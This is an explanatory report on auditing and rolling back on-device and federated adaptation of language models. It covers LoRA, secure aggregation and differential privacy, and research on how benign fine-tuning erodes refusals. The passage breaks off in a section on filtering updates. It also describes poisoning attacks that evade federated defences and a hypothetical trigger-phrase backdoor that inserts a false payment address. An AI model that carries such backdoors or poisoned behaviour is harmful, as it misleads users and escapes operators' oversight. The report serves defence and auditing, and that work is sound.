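# Auditing and rolling back models that adapt on users' devices while the data stays there

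## Models that adapt on the device, and what their operator can see

On-device adaptation means changing a machine-learning model on the phone, computer or hospital server where it runs, using data held there. More usually, a company gathers data in its own data centre, trains one model and ships identical copies. If the company lets those copies adapt, they can fit local language, patients or habits without it collecting private material. But it loses its ordinary means of checking the product, because it can no longer read the training data and, in some designs, cannot obtain the resulting model either.

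Much of the practice descends from federated learning, which trains one model across many data holders without pooling their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. In this report, the shared model is the common model, and the operator is the organisation that distributes it and is responsible for it.

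A hypothetical writing assistant runs on one million phones. It is a language model that suggests sentences, rewrites messages and declines some requests, such as help with a threatening letter. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. At night, some of the phones train the shared model on their owners' writing and send the changes in weights to the operator, who merges them into the next version for everybody. Each phone also trains a personal adapter, a small add-on that picks up its owner's style and never leaves the phone.

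### One round of federated averaging

The operator's server picks a random group of phones and sends each one the current weights, wₜ. Every chosen phone then trains on its own examples in small batches. For each batch b it computes how the prediction error ℓ would change if the weights changed, and takes a small step of size η in the direction that lowers the error: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b). After one or more passes over its data, phone k returns its new weights, wᵏₜ₊₁. The server takes a weighted average:

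wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

Here nₖ is the number of examples on phone k and n is the total across the phones in the round, so a phone with more examples counts for more. A phone can equally well send only its update, which is the difference between its new weights and the old ones.

Suppose three phones start with the same model weight, 0.50. Phone A trains on 100 examples and ends at 0.60, phone B trains on 300 and ends at 0.40, and phone C trains on 600 and ends at 0.55. The new shared weight is the average, weighted by number of examples: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51. The phones' updates were +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05, so each phone moved the weight at least five times as far as the average update of +0.01. Countless other combinations of updates would have given the same 0.51.

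Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different 600 images, and averaged their weights. The result was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging meets this second condition because it sends every phone the same starting weights in each round.

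Each round involves only a small fraction of the fleet. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 phones per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training. For the writing assistant, 5,000 phones would be 0.5 percent of the fleet. The other 99.5 percent contribute nothing to that round but still receive the final model.

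### The personal adapter

Training every weight of a language model separately for each owner would be costly, and each phone would end up with a complete model of its own. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, called matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

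W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Training changes only A and B. Because B starts out as all zeros, the correction is zero at first and the adapted model begins exactly where the shared model stands. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA.)

A matrix of 2048 by 2048 holds 4,194,304 weights. At rank 16, A and B each hold 2048 × 16 = 32,768 weights, so together they add 65,536, or 1.6% of the original number. If the writing assistant adapts 96 matrices of this size, its adapter has about 6.3 million weights and takes up 12.6 megabytes at two bytes each. The adapters from all one million phones would take up 12.6 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives, but the operator can't collect them without breaking its promise of privacy.

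A small adapter can change a model a great deal, so an operator can't assume from a small file that the model has changed little. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full retraining on their test tasks, and that a rank of one or two was sometimes enough for GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide.

How W₀ can be restored depends on how the phone stores the adapter. If A and B are in a separate file, the phone can delete that file and is left with W₀. Some systems instead add BA to W₀ and store only the sum, which saves computation each time the model runs. Recovering W₀ then requires either subtracting the same BA or having a saved copy of W₀.

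### Three objects, three kinds of failure

The writing assistant has three parts that can fail independently. A fault in the shared model reaches a million people, but the operator has the weights and can test them for as long as it likes before release. An update exists only between the end of training on one phone and the merge on the server, but an update from a broken or hostile phone can damage the model that everyone receives. Checking updates before the merge is useful, but it does not replace checking the merged model, because thousands of updates that each look normal can add up to a bad result.

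A fault in a personal adapter affects one person, and the operator may never learn about it. If the training recipe is flawed, a hundred thousand phones may develop much the same fault, each in a different file, so there is no single file to inspect.

Each suggestion a phone's owner sees comes from the shared model and the adapter together, and the adapter was trained to correct one particular version of the shared model. When the operator ships a new version, every phone that keeps its old adapter runs a combination that nobody has tested.

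### Phones, hospitals and banks

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, which runs among phones and similar devices, from cross-silo learning, which runs among organisations. Cross-device systems can include up to ten billion devices. The server does not address phones by name, and each phone will probably take part only once in a training task. In each round, 5% or more of the participating phones drop out because of battery problems, network problems or interruptions by the owner. Cross-silo systems usually have between 2 and 100 members, each of which has a name, is almost always reachable and can carry information from one round to the next.

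*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training for Google's Japanese keyboard model, and that 8.5 million of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. Any audit that relies on whichever phones are available would have the same skew.

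Federated learning between organisations faces different difficulties. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, many of them in healthcare or finance. Few mentioned communication overhead, a focus of much of the research. They spoke of trust between the parties, privacy law, unequal contributions and the lack of clear standards for evaluation, and their suggested remedies included contracts and a central coordinator. An operator that sees something odd from a hospital can call and may have a contract that requires the hospital to investigate, but it has neither option when the source is a phone.

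Averaging also protects participants less when there are few of them. If only two hospitals take part and both learn the combined result, each can subtract its own contribution to find the other's.

In both settings the operator cannot examine the training data as a whole. The European Union's data protection briefing *tech dispatch federated learning* (2025) points out that nobody can compare one source with another when the data stays where it is, so errors that a central team would catch by cross-checking have to be caught some other way.

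### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Keeping the text on the phone does not make the update anonymous. McMahan and colleagues gave the simple example of a model that only registers which words occur, where the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the owner typed. Updates to large neural networks reveal the text less directly, but the European Union briefing warns against assuming that weights or updates are anonymous. Two techniques reduce what an update reveals, but both limit what an auditor can see.

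Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of many updates but no individual update. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. In the three-phone example, each phone's update multiplied by its number of examples is 10 for A, −30 for B and 30 for C. Suppose A and B share the number 57, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C share 20, which C adds and A subtracts, and B and C share 81, which B adds and C subtracts.

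- A sends 10 + 57 − 20 = 47.
- B sends −30 − 57 + 81 = −6.
- C sends 30 + 20 − 81 = −31.

The messages add up to 10, the true total, and dividing by the 1,000 examples gives the same +0.01 as before. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that a single message looks random, and they can handle phones that drop out partway through. The server can no longer recover B's text from its update or tell that B was the phone pulling the weight down.

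Differential privacy limits what the released result can reveal about any one person, whoever looks at it. Formally, let M be the training procedure, with its randomness, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in one person's contribution. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With small ε and δ, almost any result is about as likely with a given person's data as without it. To achieve this, the system caps the size of each phone's contribution and adds random noise to the sum. If the cap in the example is 30, the noise must be roughly that large or larger to hide whether B took part, and it would obscure a total of 10. If 5,000 phones each pushed the weight by 10, the total would be 50,000 and the same noise would hardly matter. The guarantee therefore takes little accuracy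 from a sum over many phones, but much more when four hospitals each want to hide their whole contribution, or when an operator wants to know what is going wrong on twenty phones.

Secure aggregation alone does not limit what the sum can reveal, so designers often combine the two techniques. Daly and colleagues explain that Google's earlier keyboard system did so because its server could otherwise have read each upload. In the system's 2026 successor, phones instead upload encrypted training data to secure hardware. Neither technique is evidence about how the model behaves, since a model trained with a very strict privacy guarantee can still write a threatening letter.

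### What the operator may hold

The table lists what could be available to the writing assistant's operator, assuming the operator keeps its promise about raw data.

| | Raw data | Adapted weights | Outputs | Aggregated measurements | Signed statements about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | No | Yes, every version | Yes, for any prompt the operator writes | Yes, if phones test the model on local data | Possible, for the merging program |
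| Update on its way to the server | No | One by one without secure aggregation; only the sum with it | Only if the operator can read the single update and apply it to a copy | Yes, such as the number of phones in the round | Possible, for the training program on the phone |
| Personal adapter | No | No | No, unless the owner sends some | Only if the phone runs tests and reports | Possible, for the training program on the phone |

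An aggregated measurement is a figure such as the share of phones on which the assistant failed a test. A signed statement about code, usually from the phone's or server's hardware, identifies the program that ran but doesn't show how the model it produced behaves.

Lacking the data limits an operator differently from lacking the adapted model. With the shared model, the operator lacks only the data, so it can still test the model's behavior. For example, it can ask the assistant for a threatening letter ten thousand times in different words and count the refusals, without using anyone's private messages. But if the model produces a telephone number, the operator cannot tell whether the number is invented or belongs to someone whose phone took part in training. It also has to guess what people actually ask for.

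The operator lacks both for a personal adapter, and even the letter test has to run on the phone. More data would not fix this. If an owner complained and forwarded the offensive suggestion with the message that prompted it, the operator might still be unable to reproduce the fault without the adapter. For questions about refusals and other safe behaviour, running a test on the device is more useful than getting the data out.

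### What is in use

Keyboards and speech recognition have used federated learning for years. According to Avent and colleagues, by 2019 Google was using it to train its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in iOS 13 for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". Daly and colleagues also list next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies at Google, and personalised speech recognition for Siri. These models are small by present standards. The largest model Google has trained so far on its new system has 10 million weights.

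Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower body of data, is at an earlier stage on phones. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MobileFineTuner*, looked at 13 recent methods for fine-tuning on private data and found that only two had been run on phones. They then wrote software to fine-tune models on phones and tried it with 28 students over three months. A smartwatch recorded each student's steps, heart rate and sleep. An app on the phone turned the records into 8,000 questions and answers and used them at night to train a LoRA adapter of rank 8 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights. Each phone trained its own adapter, and no server merged them.

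GPT-5.5, acting as judge, scored the adapted models above the original in all five categories of health question. The study did not report whether three months of nightly training had weakened the model's refusals. The operator of the writing assistant also cannot use this grading method, because an outside judge can only score answers that have left the phone. The students in the study were volunteers who had consented to research.

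On a phone with 16 gigabytes of memory, fine-tuning the same half-billion-weight model on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, took 26 hours and 76 kilojoules. That is slightly more energy than a full charge of a 5,000 mAh battery. Fine-tuning a model with a billion weights took 143 hours.

There is no clear public example of a consumer product that fine-tunes a language model on its owner's phone, though a little-noticed one may exist. Phone hardware is starting to support it. Electronic Design's *Multiple Big Cores Plus NPU Target Top-of-the-Line Smartphones* (2025) lists on-device LoRA training among the features of MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 phone chip. Developers also have tools for it, including the one in Tether Data's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs*, which trains adapters on the graphics chips of phones from several makers.

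Apple let app developers add LoRA adapters to the language model built into its devices. People often cite this as a counterexample, but mistakenly, because developers train the adapters before users install them. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* instructs developers to train on their own dataset, using a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors. Users' phones then download the finished file, of about 160 megabytes, from a server. None of the handicaps above apply, since the developer holds the data and the weights and can test the adapter before release. Apple's adapters do illustrate the problem with versions, because developers had to train a new one for each version of the underlying model. According to a June 2026 reply in Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on the company's developer forum, support for the adapters stops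 with version 27 of its operating systems.

### Auditing, monitoring and rolling back

Auditing means examining one identified model, update or adapter to answer a stated question, and keeping evidence that someone else can check. The question may be about procedure, such as whether a phone ran the agreed training program within the agreed limits, or about behaviour, such as whether the assistant still declines to write a threatening letter when it uses this adapter. These need separate checks, because an adapter can write the letter even if the phone followed the procedure perfectly, or behave well even if the phone did not.

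Monitoring means repeating the same measurements over time and across many devices to detect changes. A March audit of the writing assistant is no evidence about the adapters in June, after ninety more nights of training.

Rolling back means replacing the model or adapter in use with an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint, or removing it altogether. The operator can restore last month's shared model on its server in minutes, but phones keep running the faulty version until they connect and install the old one. Even then, each phone still has its personal adapter, which may have been trained on top of the faulty model for weeks.

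## How local adaptation makes a model unsafe

An adaptation is unsafe if it makes the model do something harmful that the shared model would not have done and that the operator has committed to preventing. This depends on the model's behaviour rather than on how much its weights have changed. An adapter can change every sentence the writing assistant suggests without doing harm, and an adapter that changes almost nothing can still be unsafe if the assistant now helps write threatening letters.

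Ordinary loss of quality means the assistant gets worse at its job, for example by copying its owner's spelling mistakes. Safety erosion means it loses refusals or other safe behaviour, which can happen even when all the training data is harmless and nobody intends it. Poisoning means deliberately training on bad data, or sending a manipulated update, to change the model that everyone receives. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. These categories overlap because poisoning is an act, and the poisoner may be aiming for erosion or a backdoor.

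Loss of quality is the easiest of these for an operator to notice, because owners reject more suggestions when the suggestions get worse, and phones can report the acceptance rate. The operator would still miss losses in tasks that an owner rarely attempts. For example, an assistant that has adapted to short English work messages may have become bad at French without any change in its acceptance rate.

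### Erosion from harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They found that training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, made models refuse less often, as Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) recount in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless data, or on ten deliberately harmful examples, was enough to make it answer harmful requests. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same weakness.

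Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 adapted versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights by training them on five harmless datasets, mostly with LoRA. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it started its answer with a plan.

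How much refusals weakened depended on the training data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, weakened them in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points in harmful answers. Dolly, a similar collection, did so in 18 of the 21 runs, and a set of programming tasks in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, though the mathematics problems raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs on the same model and data also differed by up to 26 points when only the random seed changed, so two phones with identical messages could lose different amounts of safety.

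LoRA slows the loss of safety but does not reliably prevent it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca with and without LoRA. They measured how often each version answered harmful requests unsafely and how well it scored on the MMLU exam questions.

| Training | Unsafe answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
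| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The last row should worry an operator most, because unsafe answers have risen sevenfold while the exam score has dropped by only three points. A test of general ability would barely show the change. A phone that learns from 50 messages a night reaches 5,000 in 100 nights. The same LoRA training, however, raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers only from 7.3% to 9.1%. The study's highest rate, 85.7%, came from training all the weights of a Llama model that had received extra safety training and had previously given no unsafe answers.

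Fine-tuning on harmless data can make speech models less safe too. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on harmless spoken questions and measured the jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. On one set of test requests, the rate for one model, Kimi-Audio, rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training on the quarter of the harmless questions closest in meaning to harmful ones. Training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.38%, and training on a random half lowered it to 2.88%. The 87.12% result is therefore not typical, but a large fleet will contain some bad cases. If one owner in a thousand had such data, a thousand phones in a fleet of a million would be affected.

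A written test may also be a poor measure of how a model handles spoken requests. When Roh and colleagues trained another model, Audio Flamingo 3, on written transcripts, its jailbreak rate on spoken requests fell from 7.69% to 2.12%. Training on recordings of the same questions instead raised it to 20.19%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse (*Safety Offset Learning*, October 2026). A content filter found nothing harmful in the training data, but the average harmfulness of the model's answers to a standard set of harmful requests reached 2.82, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The model had apparently learned to refuse less in general. Its refusal rate on ordinary requests hardly changed, from 3.0% to 3.5%, so everyday use would not have revealed the problem. The researchers wrote the training requests to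 provoke refusals, so the result does not show how often this happens with natural data.

In the same study, training on ordinary Alpaca data gave a score of only 1.13, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Cao and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues on the same model. The studies differed in data version, training settings and scoring, and it is unclear which of these explains the gap. An operator therefore has to measure the rate of safety erosion for its own model and training recipe instead of taking one from the literature.

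### Why the refusals disappear

One explanation is forgetting, in which the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests as it learns new material. Qi and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies methods against forgetting as a remedy.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its adapted versions. To see how well a probe still worked, they measured the distance between its scores for the two groups:

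d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

Retention is d′ in the adapted model divided by d′ in the original, so it is 1 if the probe separates the groups as well as before. At the last word of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last marker before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in the versions that had lost refusals and 0.87 in the others.

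The adapted models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer led to a refusal. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The result was somewhat weaker on requests from other collections, where median retention at the last word fell to 0.84 in the versions that had lost refusals.

Guo and colleagues came to a similar view by other means. After training on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, ten examples of safe behaviour brought unsafe answers back to 0%. In one model, making the answer begin with an apology cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to about 35% without any training. A model that had forgotten what is harmful would be unlikely to recover so easily. They also copied the activity of the last layer from the original model into the adapted one, which recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.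 This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer almost determines the next word, so copying its activity nearly copies the original model's answer.

Roh and colleagues also found that their speech models still detected harmful content after they stopped refusing it. They said that in text models, by contrast, training overwrites both abilities. But they took that contrast from earlier work, and the 138 text models studied by Cao and colleagues are strong evidence against it.

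If recognition survives adaptation, a detector that the operator calibrates on the shared model may keep working inside an adapted one. Cao and colleagues found that the probe at the last marker could rank adapted versions of a model by how much refusal they had lost, without those versions having to generate any answers. Its readings were not comparable between models, so an operator would have to recalibrate it for each new shared model.

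### Which examples do the damage

Some researchers blame a minority of training examples whose updates conflict with the earlier safety training. To test this, Guo and colleagues compared 100 random Alpaca examples with 100 selected for low conflict. One Llama model gave unsafe answers to 83.0% of harmful requests after training on the random examples and to 54.2% after training on the low-conflict ones. With a second selection method, one of the three low-conflict sets reduced safety more than the random set did.

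Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that the choice of examples made a much larger difference. They first worked out two directions in which a model's weights can move: a danger direction, from training a copy on harmful answers, and a safety direction, from training a copy to prefer safe ones. They then calculated how each harmless example z would change the weights and compared that change with both directions:

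risk(z) = Σₘ (⟨uₘ, dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ, sₘ⟩)

Here m runs over the weight matrices that LoRA adapts, uₘ is the change that the example causes in matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions. All three vectors have length one, so ⟨uₘ, dₘ⟩ is 1 if the change points in the danger direction, 0 if it is at right angles to it and −1 if it points the opposite way. A high score means that the example moves the model more towards danger than towards safety, even if its text looks harmless.

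To check the scores, researchers divided examples from Dolly into five groups of 1,000 by risk score and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the copies answered 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55% of harmful requests. Scores from Qwen3-8B also sorted the data correctly for a model four times its size.

Part of the disagreement may come from how aggressively each team trained. Guo and colleagues changed all the weights in the comparison above. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* mostly used LoRA, and in its one test with all weights it took steps a tenth as large. In that test, training on the riskiest group led to only 10.73% harmful answers. It is plausible that large steps on all the weights do damage with almost any data, and that the choice of data matters more in gentler training. The operator sets the step size in the training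 program, so it can control this without seeing any data.

There is no settled list of risky formats either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most harm, but mathematics was among the safer material in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Risk scores make such a list unnecessary, but calculating them requires the examples themselves, so for the writing assistant, each phone would have to do the scoring.

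The same study also tracked models during training. As Qwen3-8B learned from 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights at first moved rapidly in the danger direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-3.1-8B declined more evenly on Alpaca. An adapter that passes a safety test after one month may therefore be close to a sharp drop in safety, and an operator who extrapolates from a gentle early decline could badly underestimate later losses.

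### Poisoning

Harmful material can enter the training data by accident. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call people who upload it this way unintentional attackers and consider them more common than deliberate ones. For instance, *FedDetox* (2026) describes emotionally charged emails that act as toxic training data. A server that receives only weights cannot directly tell an accident from an attack.

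In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) measured what a deliberate attack can do to a shared model. They simulated ten participants who jointly trained Llama2-7B with LoRA. Seven trained on ordinary conversations, and three on harmful requests with harmful answers. Each had 500 examples, and the server picked three of the ten to train in each of 100 rounds.

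Without poisoning, an automatic judge rated 66.2% of the merged model's answers to harmful requests as safe. With the three poisoners, this fell to 26.0% with one set of harmful data and 11.4% with another. When the honest participants trained on a different collection of conversations, the share fell from 43.3% to 12.3% and 5.8%, respectively. Helpfulness scores changed little, so an operator that tested only usefulness would have released the poisoned model. The starting model had no safety training, which helps explain why even the unpoisoned results were poor. The experiment therefore shows how poisoners can stop a model from becoming safe, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they can undo existing safety training.

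Ye and colleagues then tried six established defences, which compare the participants' updates and exclude, reduce or outvote those that look unusual. None raised the share of safe answers by more than 5.4 points. One, Krum, gave zero weight to two honest participants. The updates of honest and malicious participants did not form separate groups. Ye and colleagues think this is because training on ordinary conversations and training on harmful ones both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. The difference lies in the content of the requests, which the server never sees. Research on the problem has continued, for example in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026).

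Secure aggregation would rule out even these comparisons.

Repairing the merged model worked better than trying to find who had poisoned it. The server trained it for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers. When a separate language model wrote these examples, the share of safe answers rose from 26.0% to 84.2%, well above the result without poisoning. Examples written by the damaged model raised it to 72.9%, and existing public data to 44.2%. The operator of the writing assistant could repair its shared model this way without knowing who had poisoned it, or whether anyone had, but it could not do the same centrally for personal adapters.

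The attack involved 30% of the participants, and Ye and colleagues kept that share when they repeated it with 50 and 100 participants. The same share would be three participants in a group of ten hospitals, but 300,000 phones in the writing assistant's fleet. We can infer little from the experiment about what a few hundred hostile phones could do.

A poisoner may also want to plant bias rather than reduce refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes doing this through safety training. A poisoned federated model in the paper kept high overall safety scores, so an operator that measured only the average would have missed the poisoning.

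### Backdoors

Good test results are even less informative when a model has a backdoor. Suppose someone alters the writing assistant's shared model so that it inserts a false payment address whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The operator would see normal quality, normal refusals and satisfied owners, and would miss the backdoor unless a test happened to include the phrase. If each random test prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of containing the phrase, 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of finding the backdoor.

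Erosion is easier to find than a backdoor because it usually affects many requests, so a modest number of test prompts can reveal it. The repair that worked for Ye and colleagues is also less dependable against a backdoor, which can survive further safety training.

A personal adapter can develop behavior that resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it. If an owner is rude to only one colleague, the assistant may learn to be rude whenever that colleague's name appears. A test that doesn't include the name would miss this behavior.

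### Six silent failures

In *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, Oh and Bui (2026) examine faults that arise without an attacker. They call a failure silent when the model's behaviour gets worse and the privacy protections of federated learning make that hard to detect. They distinguish six such failures, listed here with hypothetical examples from the writing assistant.

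| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | Skewed local data increases differences in how the model treats groups of people | Job applications for women become more modest than those for men |
| Confidence miscalibration | The model's confidence stops matching its accuracy | The assistant confidently fills in wrong opening hours for local shops |
| Fairness collapse | Merging updates from different users makes the model much better for some than for others | Suggestions improve for most owners but get worse for speakers of a minority dialect |
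| Adaptation misalignment | Narrow local training damages general ability or safety within one round | A night of training on a crime novel weakens refusals |
| Out-of-domain degradation | The model gets worse outside its local speciality | A lawyer's assistant can no longer write a birthday card |
| Alignment erosion | Safe behaviour declines over many rounds | Each version of the shared model refuses slightly fewer threatening letters |

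The last of these has a simple mathematical form. Let S(F, c) be a score between 0 and 1 for how well model F complies with a rule c, such as "do not help with threats". Each round of training starts from the merged model of the previous round, so small losses can add up. If every round costs the same amount δ, then after T rounds the shared model scores

S(F_T, c) = S(F₀, c) − Tδ

where F₀ is the original model. With a starting score of 0.98 and a loss of 0.002 per round, the score after 100 rounds is 0.78. Suppose the operator compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a drop of up to 0.01. It would never raise an alarm. A comparison with the original model would raise one after six rounds.

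Equal steps are a simplification. Oh and Bui argue only that small losses may compound, and they did not measure this in a running system. Losses might also cancel out, level off, or precede a sudden collapse, as in Qwen3-8B.

### Is the monitoring gap structural?

Oh and Bui examined twelve benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models or training methods, to show that current tools would miss such failures. Six were designed for federated learning and six for models that a tester can access directly. Oh and Bui rated whether each benchmark measures each of the six failures directly, partly or not at all.

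They found that four of the six ordinary benchmarks measure alignment erosion directly. None of the federated benchmarks do, and only FedLLM-Bench covers it even partly. They conclude that this gap follows from the privacy design of federated learning and is more than an oversight by toolmakers.

The survey can't establish that much because it is part of a position paper, its ratings involve judgement, as the paper acknowledges, and it includes no new measurements of deployed systems. It shows that these benchmarks do not combine federated training with thorough tests of behaviour, but not that doing so is impossible. In 2024, Ye and colleagues had already trained a model with federated learning and tested it on harmful requests. FedLLM-Bench's partial rating also suggests that some of the gap comes from what researchers have chosen to build.

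The claim is mostly wrong for the shared model, because the operator of the writing assistant can test every version and so calculate S(F_T, c) after each round. But secure aggregation would prevent the operator from tracing a decline to particular phones.

The claim is much stronger for personal adapters. Oh and Bui point out that the server can't calculate a compliance score for each participant without local outputs, and a better benchmark on the operator's own servers would not change that. But the phone can still run a test. Oh and Bui also call for audits that combine results from many participants, so they assume the gap can be at least partly closed. Privacy thus determines where the test has to run and how much detail it can send back, and it makes rare failures in small groups especially hard to detect.

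### A nurse's phone

A nurse might use the writing assistant for handover notes and messages to colleagues. The shared model replaces anatomical terms with euphemisms and sometimes refuses to complete a sentence about an overdose. The nurse ignores these suggestions and types the plain words, and the phone trains its adapter on that text every night.

After two months on the nurse's phone, the assistant readily writes "foul-smelling discharge" and includes the drug and the dose in a note about an overdose, which is wanted adaptation. It now also helps write a threatening letter to a neighbour, which is erosion, since nursing doesn't require it. Other changes are harder to classify because whether a change in the adapter is right can depend on who is using the phone. A nurse on a ward who asks what amount of a common painkiller is dangerous needs a direct answer, but a distressed teenager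 who has borrowed the phone and asks the same question needs a different one.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on medical exam questions left refusals almost unchanged, so medical content alone may not be the problem. The nurse's phone trains on harmless text that the shared model tended to avoid writing. That is closer to *Safety Offset Learning*, in which training a model to answer requests it had wrongly refused also weakened its other refusals. If the same happens here, the shared model's avoidance of clinical language is part of the cause. The operator could reduce the risk by training the shared model to write such language readily before release, so that adapters have less refusal to unlearn.

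Filtering the nurse's data would be difficult. Cao and colleagues tested their probes on harmless requests that look harmful, like much of what a nurse writes. The probe at the last marker, which is closer to the original model's inclination to refuse, flagged 47% to 83% of them, so a filter based on it would block much of the wanted adaptation. The probe at the last word of the request flagged only 1% to 6%, but it also caught only 27% to 51% of the truly harmful requests from the new collections.

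The nurse can tell whether the plain language is useful, but has no reason to ask for a threatening letter and so may never discover that the assistant would write one. The operator can't read the notes, but it can send the phone a fixed set of requests for threatening letters and ask how many the assistant declined. Neither the nurse nor the operator is the best judge of the painkiller question. Clinicians could write pairs of requests about the same subject in different situations, one that the assistant should answer and one that it should treat with more caution.

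Suppose they write 50 pairs, each with one ward request and one request that calls for caution. Before adaptation, the assistant answers 20 of the ward requests and handles 48 of the others cautiously. After adaptation, it answers 47 of the ward requests. If it is still cautious with 46 of the others, it has become more useful and lost little caution. If it is cautious with only 15, the adapter has weakened its caution well beyond the ward. The operator can see this difference without the nurse's notes, but can't tell which messages caused the change or whether the 50 pairs resemble what the nurse actually asks.

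## What the weights of an update reveal without the data

Inspecting weights means examining the numbers in an update, adapter or model for signs of how it was trained or how it will behave. A behavioural test gives the model a prompt and examines the answer. To test the writing assistant, the operator would ask it for a threatening letter, while to inspect it, the operator would compute statistics on the adapter's matrices A and B and compare them with those of adapters of known quality.

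An inspector who examines the weights can screen thousands of adapters without running a language model and doesn't have to guess the right prompt, which matters most for backdoors. But nobody can tell just by looking at the weights whether the model will refuse a request. The inspector needs something to compare them with, such as labelled examples of good and bad adapters, and the result is only as reliable as that comparison.

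### Filtering updates before the merge

Ye and colleagues found that established filters could not identify participants who trained on harmful answers. *Safe-FedLLM* reports that a trained filter can, in a similar set-up with newer models. The table shows the share of the merged model's answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated as safe, for one pairing of harmless and harmful data and with no filter.

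| Poisoners among ten participants | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 24.4% |

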